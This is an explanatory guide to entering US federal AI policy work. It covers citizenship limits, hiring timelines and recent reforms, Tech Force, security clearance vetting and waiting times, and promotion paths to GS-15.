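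Unlike nuclear weapons, the most capable AI systems are built by private companies, which employ many non-citizens to do it. The government may therefore be unable to hire someone who helped train the model it wants to test. Keeping non-citizens away from intelligence and from final decisions on export controls seems reasonable. Excluding them from unclassified technical work at the testing centre seems much harder to justify, and OPM could use its existing power to make exceptions there.

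### What remains open

**Think tanks** are the most obvious choice for someone on a temporary visa. They are private employers, so neither Ford's order nor Section 704 applies to them. The main obstacle is visa sponsorship, which small organisations may not want to pay for. However, nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the annual cap on new H-1B work visas. Contractors such as RAND can also hire non-citizens, but usually can't assign them to projects that use classified material.

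Congress is the best option for a permanent resident who wants to work inside government, at least while Section 704 keeps its present form. Section 704 may not apply to fellows paid by an outside organisation, because it restricts only what the government pays its own employees. Fellowship programmes and host offices can set their own citizenship rules, so applicants should ask about them before applying.

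**Outside advice** doesn't require a government job. Foreign researchers can brief congressional staff, publish analysis and testify at hearings if a committee invites them. They can also comment on proposed federal rules, and agencies have to respond to significant comments whether or not a citizen wrote them.

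## How long does federal hiring take, and have reforms made it faster?

Federal hiring took an average of 101 days in both fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024 (the government's fiscal year ends on 30 September). The Office of Personnel Management's target is 80 days, the same as in 2011, when the average was just over 100. Reforms since 2025 have changed what applicants have to do, but there is little public evidence so far that they have made hiring faster.

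### A competitive hire, step by step

Suppose a manager at the Commerce Department wants to hire an analyst to work on AI export rules. The job is in the competitive service, so she can't simply give it to the best person she knows. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) is a good guide to the steps she must follow, though agencies can add steps or change their order.

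An October 2025 executive order required each agency to set up a strategic hiring committee, which must approve every vacancy before the agency fills it. Agencies must also write annual staffing plans and update them every quarter.

The next step is the job analysis, a list of the job's tasks and the skills they require. The agency can reuse an old analysis if the job hasn't changed much. That saves time for jobs that come up every year, but it helps less with AI jobs that didn't exist three years ago. For those, the manager can start from the model of AI work skills that OPM published in April 2024, which is included in OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Resources*.

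The agency then advertises the job on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site. Regulations list 18 things the advert must contain, including the starting pay and how veterans claim preference. Applicants send a résumé of no more than two pages.

After the deadline, personnel staff remove applicants who are ineligible, for instance because of citizenship, and then those who lack the minimum qualifications. They score the rest on one or more assessments, such as a written test, a work sample or a structured interview, and rank them. Since September 2025, agencies have used the "rule of many", under which they set a cut-off and send the manager everyone who meets it. If 60 people pass the test for the export job, the agency could send her the top ten, or everybody with at least 85 points.

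Veterans' preference adds 5 points to the scores of most eligible veterans and 10 to those of disabled veterans, so a veteran who scores 88 on the test would rank above a nonveteran who scores 92. To hire the nonveteran instead, the manager would have to give written reasons for passing over the veteran, and someone else would have to accept them.

The list that reaches the manager is called a certificate. She has a lot of freedom from this point, because federal law sets few rules for interviews. A manager might interview ten people once each or two people twice.

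Under OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan*, the hiring committee must also review the chosen candidate's résumé, interview notes and other papers, and approve the choice, before the agency can make a tentative offer. The offer is tentative because the candidate must still pass vetting, which can take much longer if the job needs a security clearance. The agency then makes a final offer and agrees on a start date.

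### What the 101 days measure

Time-to-hire is the number of calendar days from when a manager confirms that a post must be filled to the new employee's first day. OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* comes from 24 large agencies, which also report the time until a candidate accepts a tentative offer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) divides the average hiring time into 55 days from the request to an accepted offer and another 46 days from acceptance to the first day. If the Commerce manager confirmed her vacancy on 1 March 2027 and both stages took the average time, her analyst would accept on 25 April and start on 10 June. Meeting the 80-day target would move the start date to 20 May.

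Three weeks is a modest gain, but it could matter for urgent work. If an agency had needed to hire someone to meet one of the 60-day deadlines in the June 2026 executive order, the new employee would, on average, have arrived 41 days after the deadline.

The split also shows why the target is difficult to reach. Most of the recent reforms concern adverts, tests and lists of candidates, which come before the offer. If the second part still takes 46 days, agencies will have to cut the first part from 55 days to 34, a reduction of almost 40%.

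The average leaves out several kinds of delay:

- **Posts that nobody fills.** OPM calculates the average from completed hires, so a cancelled search doesn't affect it.
- **Hiring freezes.** President Trump froze most civilian hiring from 20 January to 15 October 2025, with exceptions for national security, immigration enforcement and public safety. A post could stay empty for nearly nine months and still count as an 80-day hire, if the agency started the paperwork after the freeze.
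- **Waiting for permission.** The clock starts when the manager's request enters the system. Any time she spends before that on persuading a committee to approve the post may not count.
- **Failed applications.** Someone who applies for six jobs and gets the last one may have been looking for a year, but the data will contain one hire of ordinary length.

The last of these probably matters most to applicants. They don't experience the first few weeks of the 101 days, though, because the agency spends them writing the job advert.

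The average federal hiring time fell from roughly 180 days to just over 100 in the year to July 2011, according to Federal News Network's *Hiring times down, but still not fast enough* (2011). The average was about the same in 2024, although three presidents had tried to improve federal hiring by then. Large improvements are therefore possible, at least when hiring starts out very slow, but the lack of progress between 2011 and 2024 gives some reason to doubt that another order to reach 80 days will be enough.

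OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) gives the latest government-wide average time-to-hire as 101 days, but that figure is from fiscal 2024, before the current reforms. OPM also runs a public time-to-hire dashboard, but it covers only "mission critical occupations", the jobs that agencies consider most important. Agencies may give those jobs priority, so a lower number wouldn't prove that hiring as a whole had become faster.

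### Skills-based hiring and the Merit Hiring Plan

Skills-based hiring means choosing people by tested, job-related ability instead of by degrees or their own ratings of their experience. For years, the usual assessment for a federal job was a questionnaire in which applicants rated themselves, often from 1 to 5, on each required skill, and the agency ranked them by their scores. This rewards confidence and dishonesty. An expert who knows the limits of her knowledge might give herself a 4 on machine learning, while a beginner who has used a chatbot might give himself a 5. According to the Federation of American Scientists' map, 90% of open competitive adverts relied only on such a questionnaire and a résumé review by personnel staff.

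Both parties have wanted to change this. President Trump signed an order on skills-based hiring in 2020, the Biden administration continued the work, and the Chance to Compete Act of December 2024 told OPM to plan a move from self-ratings to real tests. The Merit Hiring Plan followed on 29 May 2025. As OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains, it was a joint memorandum from OPM and the president's domestic policy adviser. Its main instructions to agencies on skills and speed were to:

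- stop using self-ratings to rank applicants, though they can still use them to check minimum qualifications
- include at least one real assessment in every competitive hire
- drop degree requirements that a job doesn't need
- share their lists of qualified candidates with other agencies
- bring time-to-hire below 80 days
- report their progress every month, starting on 30 June 2025

Shared lists could help AI applicants a lot. If Commerce finds four good candidates for one job, it can pass the three it doesn't hire to the Energy Department, which can interview them without advertising its own job. Under the plan, agencies are also supposed to encourage people to make their USAJOBS résumés searchable, so managers can find candidates who haven't applied. This takes a few minutes and costs nothing, so it is worth doing for anyone looking for this kind of work.

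Better tests won't necessarily make hiring faster, because somebody has to design them and experts may have to mark them. The Federation's map lists delays over skills-based assessment as a common hiring problem, but it also lists inadequate certificates, which are lists without enough good candidates for the manager. A manager with a bad list may have to start again, so tests could make a typical search slightly longer and still save time overall by preventing failed searches. They might also reduce bad matches. In fiscal 2023, 33,802 civil servants quit within a year of starting, and agencies that wanted to replace them had to repeat the whole process.

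Most of what the government has published about the plan so far consists of orders and targets:

| | Before the plan | Ordered or targeted | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time-to-hire | 101 days (fiscal 2024) | 80 days in fiscal 2026 and 2027 | No later government-wide average in OPM's goals |
| Positions filled with competency-based assessments | About 20% (fiscal 2024) | 75% in fiscal 2026, then 100% in 2027 | No later share in OPM's goals |
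| Ranking by self-rating | Standard practice | Phase-out from May 2025 | OPM was still clarifying the rule in February 2026 |
| Tech Force, a central recruitment drive | Did not exist | 1,000 people in the first group | About 500 at work in November 2026 |

OPM should be able to fill in the last column, because agencies have had to send it monthly data since June 2025 (OPM, 2025). OPM scheduled its first report on agencies' compliance for summer 2026.

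Some signs suggest that the changes are going slowly. OPM's *Guidance on the Use of Self-Reported Assessments* (2026) came out nine months after the plan told agencies to start phasing out self-assessments immediately, and OPM lists resistance to eliminating them as a risk in its own goals. OPM's *CHCO Council Latest Memos*, a list of its instructions to personnel chiefs, includes new guidance on time-to-hire dated 30 September 2026, the last day of the first year in which agencies were supposed to reach 80 days.

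The administration has also added work by having the hiring committees approve each post at the start and each candidate near the end. If a committee meets every week, this might add a few days. If it meets once a month, the two approvals could take up all three weeks the plan is supposed to save. Central control may have other benefits, such as cutting posts that nobody needs, but it seems unlikely to speed up hiring.

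### The essay questions

The Merit Hiring Plan also added four short essay questions to job postings for most positions at GS-5 and above. Three ask about the applicant's commitment to the Constitution, ideas for making government more efficient, and work ethic. The other asked applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and told them to pick one or two that were significant to them. Many people saw that question as a test of political loyalty.

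The rules on these questions became stricter for agencies. In June 2025 OPM let agencies exempt some jobs where they thought it appropriate. In spring 2026 it told them that the questions were mandatory in adverts for GS-5 to GS-15 jobs, except for internal promotions and a few categories such as teachers (OPM, 2026). Applicants could leave the answers blank, and agencies weren't allowed to reject them for it. But the answers go to the hiring committee in the applicant's file, so a blank might still have made an impression on the officials who approve the choice.

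On 11 September 2026 a federal judge in Boston, George O'Toole, blocked agencies from asking applicants the question about the president's policies, in a case brought by three unions. By then the question had appeared in more than 70,000 job adverts. O'Toole thought the government probably had no legitimate interest in the political beliefs of applicants for civil service jobs (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants*). OPM had defended the question as optional and said that hiring decisions could not depend on political beliefs.

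The ruling applies only while the case continues, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), a statement from one of the groups representing the unions. *Judge halts 'favorite EO' question on federal job applications* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the judge also found he couldn't stop agencies from considering answers they already had. Agencies may therefore still have answers on file from people who responded before September.

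OPM replaced the question two weeks later. The new question is less about personal politics and more about the applicant's ability to follow instructions, according to Wagner (2026) in *Following court order, OPM replaces "favorite EO" question for jobseekers*. So applicants should still expect essay questions, including the one about their commitment to the Constitution, but not the one that caused the lawsuit.

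### Faster ways in

Agencies can fill some jobs without the full competitive process. Three alternatives come up often in AI hiring, and they differ from one another, though people tend to treat them as the same kind of shortcut.

**Direct hire** is the closest to an ordinary private-sector process. OPM can allow it when there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. The hiring agency still advertises the job and checks that applicants meet the minimum qualifications, but it doesn't have to rank them or apply veterans' preference, so it can make an offer to the first qualified person it likes. In December 2023 OPM approved direct hire across the government for several types of AI job, including programme analyst, a category that covers some policy work as well as technical work.

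**Schedule A** is a part of the excepted service for jobs where the normal examination isn't practical. Agencies use it to hire attorneys and many people with disabilities, and to fill some fellowships. They don't need to advertise these jobs on USAJOBS, although veterans' preference still applies in some form. The main drawback is that a person hired this way usually has to compete again to get a regular permanent job.

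**Term appointments** normally last one to four years. They aren't necessarily faster to fill than permanent jobs, since an agency may have to run the same competitive process. But managers can often get approval for a term job when they can't get it for a permanent one, and they can fill it using one of the faster hiring authorities.

None of these routes removes vetting. If a manager used direct hire to choose somebody within two weeks, and the second half of the process took its usual 46 days, the new employee would start after about 60 days instead of 101. Special authorities save the most time when the job needs little vetting and the manager already knows whom she wants to hire.

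Managers also have to know that the authorities exist. In fiscal 2024, 26% of hiring managers didn't know about the hiring flexibilities available to them, according to the Federation's map. An applicant who has found an interested office could therefore ask whether it has direct-hire authority for the job.

### Tech Force

Tech Force is the best recent test of how fast the government can hire when it makes a serious effort. OPM launched it in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years, and aimed for 1,000 people in the first group. Applicants apply once and are reviewed centrally, so agencies don't have to run their own searches. The figures come from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) and its earlier reports.

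| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | OPM launches the programme |
| About April 2026 | OPM starts offering candidates to agencies |
| May 2026 | About 200 hired, of whom 10 have started work |
| June 2026 | About 60 at work |
| 17 November 2026 | About 500 at work |

The programme spent its first four months recruiting and screening candidates before agencies had anyone to consider. There was then a second delay between hiring people and putting them to work. In May, about 190 of the 200 people hired hadn't started, so the number of hires greatly overstated how much help agencies were getting.

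Hiring has sped up a lot since then. Around 440 people started between June and mid-November, or nearly 90 a month. At that rate Tech Force would reach 1,000 in about May 2027, some 17 months after its launch. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, says the programme is "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that it would reach its goal. Both could easily be right, but at the current rate the programme would reach its goal late.

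Two federal officials have given reasons for the slow start. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that onboarding takes a long time even after Tech Force has found the candidates. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's approval programme for cloud software, wrote on LinkedIn in August that veterans' preference had made it difficult to hire through Tech Force. His agency temporarily put him on administrative leave after the post.

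The May figures fit Zimmer's explanation better. Veterans' preference affects who gets an offer, so it can't explain why those 190 people, who had already been chosen, were still waiting to start. Waterman may still be right that the preference slowed agencies down at an earlier stage or led them to choose different people. Centralising the search speeds up hiring only before the offer, and after the offer Tech Force ran into the same problem as ordinary hiring.

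OPM has responded partly by creating branches of Tech Force for particular departments. NASA got its own in March 2026, and the Pentagon followed in June with War Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*). Kupor said in November that more were coming (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). These branches could make it easier to match people with jobs, but they won't shorten vetting unless the departments also change how they vet.

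The larger problem for people who want to do AI policy is that Tech Force mostly hires engineers. Its members mainly build and maintain software, and few of them will draft export rules or advise a Cabinet secretary. A machine learning engineer could use it to learn how an agency works and meet its policymakers, but a graduate with a policy master's probably can't use it.

### Two earlier programmes

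The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge began with an executive order in October 2023 and brought in about 250 people over roughly a year. Tech Force has put twice as many people to work in eleven months. The comparison slightly favors Tech Force, which takes a broader range of engineers, while the Talent Surge looked specifically for people with AI skills. Agencies also did most of the Talent Surge's hiring themselves, with help from special authorities such as direct hire.

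The Talent Surge also shows that a new administration can quickly undo the results of fast hiring. New federal employees usually serve a probation period of a year or more, during which an agency can dismiss them fairly easily. Many of the AI recruits were still on probation in February 2025, when the new administration began dismissing probationary staff in large numbers.

The Presidential Management Fellows programme was much closer to what a policy graduate would want. From 1977, it recruited people with advanced degrees into two-year posts across the government that could lead to permanent jobs. It was prestigious and very competitive, but President Trump ended it by executive order in February 2025.

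The Presidential Management Fellows program had a weaker record than its reputation suggested. Over ten years, about half of the finalists never found a federal post, even though they had passed a difficult national selection process. OPM chose the finalists, but the agencies had the budgets and vacancies, so finalists still had to persuade an agency to take them, normally within a year.

That makes the end of the programme a smaller loss than it first appears, but still a loss. A 50% chance of a job that could lead to a permanent post was better than most policy graduates can get through USAJOBS. Tech Force doesn't replace the programme, because it and its department-specific branches are for technical staff.

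### After the two years

Tech Force members who started in May 2026 will finish in May 2028. Those who want to stay will generally have to apply for a permanent job through the competitive process. An agency could lose someone it has spent two years training because the person didn't want to wait, or because another applicant ranked higher on a test.

A House bill from November 2026, sponsored by Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia, would give federal technology fellows a faster path to permanent jobs (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). The idea seems sensible, since two years of observed work is a much better test of ability than a questionnaire or interview. It would also make the programme more attractive to people who want a government career but are reluctant to leave a secure job for a temporary one.

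If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to start again in the next one. The earliest Tech Force members don't finish until 2028, so the next Congress could still act in time to help them.

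## How long does a security clearance take, and which jobs need one?

A security clearance usually takes about three to eight months, and a year or more at some intelligence agencies. Many AI policy jobs don't need one, and most new workers can start before the government finishes checking them. Official waiting times for a Top Secret case in mid-2026 include both 60 days and 243 days, because the two figures count different people and different parts of the process.

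### The levels of vetting

The government vets everyone who works for it, whether or not they need a clearance. Each agency must decide whether a new employee's character and past conduct make them suitable for federal work. It looks more closely at people in "public trust" positions, where a careless or dishonest employee could do real damage without handling classified information. A clearance addresses a different risk, that someone might reveal secrets.

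| Level | What it covers | Tier of investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Public trust | Responsible duties, no classified information | Moderate or high, depending on the job |
| Secret | Information whose release could seriously damage national security | Moderate |
| Top Secret | Information whose release could do exceptionally grave damage | High |
| Top Secret with compartmented access (TS/SCI) | Intelligence that agencies restrict further, often to protect how they got it | High, sometimes with a polygraph |

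High-risk public trust jobs need the same tier of investigation as a Top Secret clearance, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. A job that involves no classified information can therefore still take a long time to vet. The Department of Energy calls a clearance an "access authorization", as its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains, and its L and Q levels match the tiers for Secret and Top Secret.

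A polygraph is a test that some intelligence and law enforcement agencies add, not a level of clearance. Most agencies don't use it. An examiner asks about matters such as espionage, crime and drug use while a machine records signs like pulse and sweating. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, lists polygraph backlogs among the reasons some cases take far longer than average.

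### Why nobody can apply alone

The security clearance process begins only after a conditional job offer, because an agency has to sponsor a person for a particular post. People therefore can't get a clearance before they look for a job, as they can with a degree.

Walsh and colleagues distinguish eligibility for a clearance from access to classified information. A favourable decision makes someone eligible, but access also requires a job that needs it, a reason to see the particular information, a signed nondisclosure agreement and any required briefing. If a cleared person moves to a post without classified work, the clearance can become inactive, though they remain eligible for a set period.

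These rules favour people who already have a clearance, such as former military officers and defence contractors. They can start work much sooner than an equally good machine learning researcher who has never worked for the government, which matters to an office that needs help next month.

### From the form to the final decision

Applicants first fill in a long questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86 for a clearance, about their past homes, jobs, foreign contacts, finances, drug use and police records. Officials at five agencies told GAO that filling it in typically takes three to ten days. Applicants are expected to answer in their own words, so they shouldn't have a chatbot write the answers.

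The agency then screens the form and may check fingerprints and a few important databases. At this point it can let a low-risk candidate start work early.

The next step is the background investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations. Investigators check records and, for many clearances, interview the candidate along with friends, neighbours, supervisors and colleagues, but they don't decide whether to grant the clearance.

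An adjudicator decides whether to grant a clearance by comparing the file with government-wide guidelines and any extra rules the agency has. Most agencies adjudicate their own employees' cases, but DCSA makes 85% of all national security clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025), presumably because it handles so many soldiers and contractors.

The checks continue after someone has a clearance. Under continuous vetting, computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records, and staff follow up on any alerts. This has largely replaced repeating the investigation every several years. An unresolved alert may stop a cleared contractor from moving to a new programme, according to a ClearanceJobs report on a meeting between DCSA and industry.

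### What delays or sinks a case

Very few facts disqualify somebody automatically. Adjudicators assess the person's whole history under 13 guidelines, which cover subjects including foreign influence, alcohol and misuse of computers. They consider how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and whether the person has changed.

**Drug use** can easily complicate a clearance application. Marijuana remains illegal under federal law, so it counts even where a state allows it or a doctor recommended it. Current use generally rules out a clearance. Past use often doesn't, particularly if it was rare and the applicant doesn't intend to repeat it. Some agencies expect a longer gap than others, so anyone who hopes to apply for cleared work next year has good reason to stop now.

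**Debt** matters mainly because it can make a person easier to bribe or pressure. A lawyer who owes $210,000 in student loans and pays on time shouldn't have a problem, but someone who has ignored a much smaller debt for two years might. Debts from illness or a layoff also look better than gambling debts, especially if the person has made a plan to repay them.

Questions about foreign contacts and property also take time. A partner's behaviour can matter too. For example, living with someone who uses illegal drugs may raise concerns about the applicant's judgement. Getting treatment for a mental health problem doesn't harm an application, and adjudicators may take it as a sign of good sense.

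Walsh and colleagues' most useful advice is probably to be as honest about drugs and arrests as about foreign contacts, because a lie on the form is often worse than what the applicant wanted to hide.

Problems with the submission itself also cause delays. DCSA rejected 2.9% of submitted cases between April and June 2026 for problems such as missing fingerprints, and each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to fix, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform. Applicants can't control the length of the queue, but they can help avoid some delays by checking the form twice and answering the investigator's calls.

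### Which AI policy jobs need one

According to Horizon, some work is unclassified at the Energy Department, OPM, the Commerce Department's testing centre and parts of Treasury. The NSA and other intelligence agencies generally require a full clearance, often TS/SCI with a polygraph.

An agency's name is only a rough guide to whether a job needs a clearance. Treasury has unclassified work, but it also helps lead the development of a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities. Three of the Energy Department's laboratories work on nuclear weapons. Two AI specialists in the same department could need very different vetting, so applicants should check the job advert for the clearance level.

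| Kind of work | Likely requirement |
|---|---|
| Federal hiring policy at OPM, or unclassified research funding at Energy | Suitability or public trust vetting |
| Unclassified model testing at Commerce | Suitability or public trust vetting |
| The classified benchmark at Treasury, NSA or CISA | A clearance |
| Analysis of foreign AI at an intelligence agency | Usually TS/SCI, often with a polygraph |

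People without a clearance can do useful work on AI policy, but they can't attend some meetings or discuss a model's classified test results, even if they understand the model better than anyone else in the office. An unclassified post is usually the better first step for someone with short timelines, since the agency can sponsor them for a clearance later if the job changes.

### How 60 days becomes 243

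The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives the shortest official figures. By mid-2026, DCSA's investigations averaged 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, and 40 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret. These averages cover only the investigation and exclude the slowest 10% of cases.

Defence contractors waited an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 for Secret, according to DCSA figures that ClearanceJobs published. Those averages cover every case, from the start of the process to the final decision. The table switches from one set of figures to the other.

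| Average days | Top Secret or high risk | Secret or moderate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, fastest 90%, in the supplement | 60 | 40 |
| The same measure in the main progress report | 67 | 49 |
| Include the slowest 10% | 82 | 57 |
| Count only defence contractors | 97 | 59 |
| Add the time needed to start the case | 117 | 80 |
| Add adjudication | 243 | 197 |

Starting and adjudicating a contractor's Top Secret case takes 146 days, which accounts for most of the 183-day gap. Adjudication alone takes 126 days, longer than the investigation. News of faster investigations may therefore mean little to a contractor whose investigation is finished and who is waiting for adjudication.

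**The convention of reporting only the fastest 90% of cases** goes back to a standard that Congress set in 2004. Including the slowest tenth raises the high-risk average from 67 days to 82, so the investigations in that tenth must have averaged more than 200 days. The council has now started to report all cases, so its newer figures will look worse than the old ones even if nothing has slowed down.

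The wait for a Secret clearance depends more on who is applying than the table suggests. Between October and December 2025, the fastest 90% of Secret cases averaged 156 days end to end for contractors and 92 days government-wide. The gap was much smaller for Top Secret, with averages of 227 days for contractors and 205 government-wide. William Henderson, a retired investigator who writes for ClearanceJobs, explains that the government-wide data include very large numbers of military recruits. He expects Defense Department civilians to wait about as long as contractors, so the contractor figures are probably the better guide for a new policy analyst there.

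The difference between 60 and 67 days is harder to explain, because both figures come from the same council for the same quarter. One may cover the end of the quarter and the other the whole quarter. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for the previous quarter gave 57 days for high-risk cases "by the end of the quarter", but the next edition gave 90 days for that same quarter.

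### Is it getting faster?

Investigations have recently become much faster. The average for the fastest 90% of high-risk investigations fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 in the spring of 2026. This reversed an earlier slowdown. GAO found that the average time for a new Top Secret clearance rose from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

The improvement may not last. The number of unfinished investigations at DCSA grew from about 101,000 to 121,000 in the spring of 2026, and the council's supplement puts it above 152,000. One cause is continuous vetting, which requires investigators to follow up on alerts about people who already have clearances. That work grew from 9,000 cases to 27,000 in one quarter.

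Automation may shorten the wait. A government service uses fixed rules to approve cases with few or no problems, saving more than 20 days for the moderate-risk public trust cases that qualify. By June 2026, 39 of the 68 agencies that the council wants to use it had signed up. DCSA is also trying AI that makes "little tiny decisions" for a human to review, according to *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The headline refers to individual checks, and a whole clearance will still take months if the file then waits four months for adjudication.

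### How accurate are the figures?

All these numbers may be unreliable. In a December 2025 review, GAO examined 305 statistics from seven agencies for spring 2024 and found that 63% were inaccurate or missing. The timing data were worse, with 36 of 42 figures wrong.

Most of those timing errors came from one mistake at DCSA. It was supposed to drop the slowest 10% of cases, measured from start to finish, and average each stage over the remaining cases. Instead it dropped the slowest 10% at each stage separately. A case with a slow first stage and a quick investigation could therefore count toward the total but not toward the first stage's average. This made each stage look faster than it was. At the General Services Administration, for example, the reported average for adjudication was 8 days when the correct figure was 14.

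The mistake affected about 95% of the government's clearances from 2020 to 2024. DCSA told GAO that it had corrected its method from the start of fiscal 2025. If so, the mistake can't explain the later fall from 157 days to 67.

GAO also found that official processing times were counted only from the day a candidate submitted the form. They left out the time spent filling it in and correcting it, which could add up to 15 days. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances, planned to include that time from fiscal 2026. But GAO wrote in 2026 that ODNI still hadn't dealt with the reliability of its data. The figures show that a clearance takes months, but they aren't reliable enough to plan a start date to the week.

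### Starting before the final decision

A preliminary determination lets someone begin work while the investigation continues. The agency reviews the person's form, fingerprints and most informative records, and accepts a small risk that the investigation will later find a problem. In the spring of 2026, these determinations took an average of 24 days for high-risk jobs and 11 days for moderate-risk ones.

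The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of the workers it vets can start work before a final decision. This estimate is only a rough guide to AI policy jobs because it covers all kinds of federal work, including low-risk posts at the Agriculture Department, and only about half of agencies had sent in data the quarter before. People who start early also may not be able to see classified information.

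An interim clearance gives someone temporary access to classified material before the final decision on their clearance. Interim clearances can save months, but agencies seem to use them unevenly, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by LawAI, a think tank on law and AI. It suggests that agencies may overestimate the risk that someone with an interim clearance will be denied a final one. People outside government can't easily check this because DCSA doesn't publish how many contractors get an interim clearance or how long they wait for it.

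A candidate with a conditional offer should ask whether they can start before their clearance is final, and what they will be allowed to work on until then. An office might let a new analyst start in June but have very little for her to do before December.

### When senior officials step in

No law requires a clearance to take months. LawAI notes that political appointees have sometimes received clearances within weeks or even days when the government needed the appointees for urgent work. It also cites *Unit X*, a 2024 book by Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff about the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, for cases where the wait fell from months to days once staff knew that an agency head or the White House cared about them.

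These stories show that much of the usual wait is time in a queue, since investigators can evidently work faster. They don't show that everyone could get a clearance in a week. A junior analyst can't count on a Cabinet secretary to intervene, and moving one file to the front makes the others wait a little longer. LawAI also doubts that understaffed teams could keep up such a pace.

The government hasn't announced a general clearance fast track for AI specialists. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to speed up technical hiring and orders work on a reserve of outside AI experts, but its public text doesn't mention faster clearances. The reserve could still help if OPM has its members vetted before anyone needs them.

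### Taking a clearance to another agency

Someone who already has a clearance can sometimes change jobs quickly. Within the Defense Department, DCSA took about two days in the spring of 2026 to approve a transfer to a job at the same clearance level or below.

Moves between departments are less predictable. The council doesn't yet measure them across the government, and GAO has found that poor computer systems make it harder for agencies to accept one another's decisions. Treasury submitted no transfer data for the quarter GAO examined, although it had handled such cases. Intelligence agencies may also want their own checks. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* warns applicants that an existing clearance may not speed up the process, though an agency may reuse an investigation from the last seven years.

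People who leave government for an AI company have to go through initial vetting again if they return after more than five years away.

### One candidate's calendar

The Commerce analyst from the earlier example accepts an offer on 25 April 2027, after the average time for the first part of federal hiring. Suppose she applied a month earlier, and the job needs a Top Secret clearance but includes some unclassified work.

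| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2027 | She applies |
| 25 April | She accepts a tentative offer, and vetting begins |
| By 5 May | She submits the form |
| Late May | The agency makes a preliminary determination |
| 10 June | She starts unclassified work |
| 18 September | Her clearance arrives, if it takes the government-wide average of 146 days |
| 24 December | Her clearance arrives, if it takes the contractor average of 243 days |

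The 146-day figure excludes the slowest 10% of cases and includes military recruits, so December is the safer guess. In that case, she would start earning a salary 11 weeks after applying but wouldn't start classified work until nine months after applying. An interim clearance could let her start classified work in June.

Hiring and clearance together take 298 days from the manager's request on 1 March. This is less than the 344 days you get by adding the 101-day average for hiring to the 243 days for the clearance, because she waits for her first day and her clearance at the same time for the 46 days between 25 April and 10 June.

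Candidates at intelligence agencies must finish the whole process before they get a final offer, and it takes nine to twelve months on average. If she had accepted a conditional offer from one on the same day in April 2027, she would probably start between late January and late April 2028 and would need another income until then.

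## How many years does it take to reach a post with real authority?

A graduate who joins an agency at GS-9 needs about five years to reach GS-15, the top of the General Schedule, even if everything goes well, and ten is more realistic. Reaching the Senior Executive Service (SES) takes longer, very roughly 13 to 18 years in government. Political appointees can skip these grades, but only when their party holds the White House, and most have already built a career elsewhere.

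### What authority means in practice

Authority is the formal power to settle a question. In AI policy, that usually means signing a rule, dividing a budget, or deciding which advice reaches a Cabinet member. An analyst who drafts a rule can have a lot of influence over it without having this authority.

In May, for example, OPM (2026) published a proposal on promotions. A Federal Register liaison signed it electronically, but only because OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had reviewed and approved it. The document also names a specialist who could answer questions. She may well have known more about promotion rules than Kupor or the liaison, but she couldn't have issued the proposal herself.

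The table shows roughly where these powers sit in a typical department.

| Level | Rules | Money | Advice to a Cabinet member |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-13 | Drafts the text | Tracks spending on a project | Writes the first version of a memo |
| GS-14 | Leads the drafting on one subject | Recommends how to spend a small budget | Edits memos and briefs the head of the office |
| GS-15 | Approves a draft before it leaves the office | Divides the office's money within limits from above | Decides which memos leave the office |
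| Career SES | Settles disputes between offices | Proposes a budget for several offices | Often decides what the political leadership sees |
| Senior appointee | Signs the rule or approves it | Settles the request that goes to the White House | Advises the secretary directly |

Agencies vary a lot, and many GS-15s are specialists who manage nobody. In a small office, a GS-14 may brief the secretary because no one else understands the subject. But someone who wants to make policy decisions, not just shape them, should probably aim for at least GS-15.

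Few posts rank above that. The Commerce Department had 421 senior executives in fiscal 2018, according to OPM's *Senior Executive Service Fiscal Year 2014*, a profile that covers the five years to 2018. Those 421 ran everything the department does, including the census and weather forecasting, so only a few could have worked on anything close to AI.

### Five promotions from GS-9 to GS-15

For decades, the time-in-grade rule limited how quickly most civil servants could be promoted. A competitive-service employee at GS-5 or above had to spend 52 weeks at one grade before moving to the next. Policy jobs normally skip GS-10, so a GS-9 entrant needs five promotions, to grades 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, which take at least five years.

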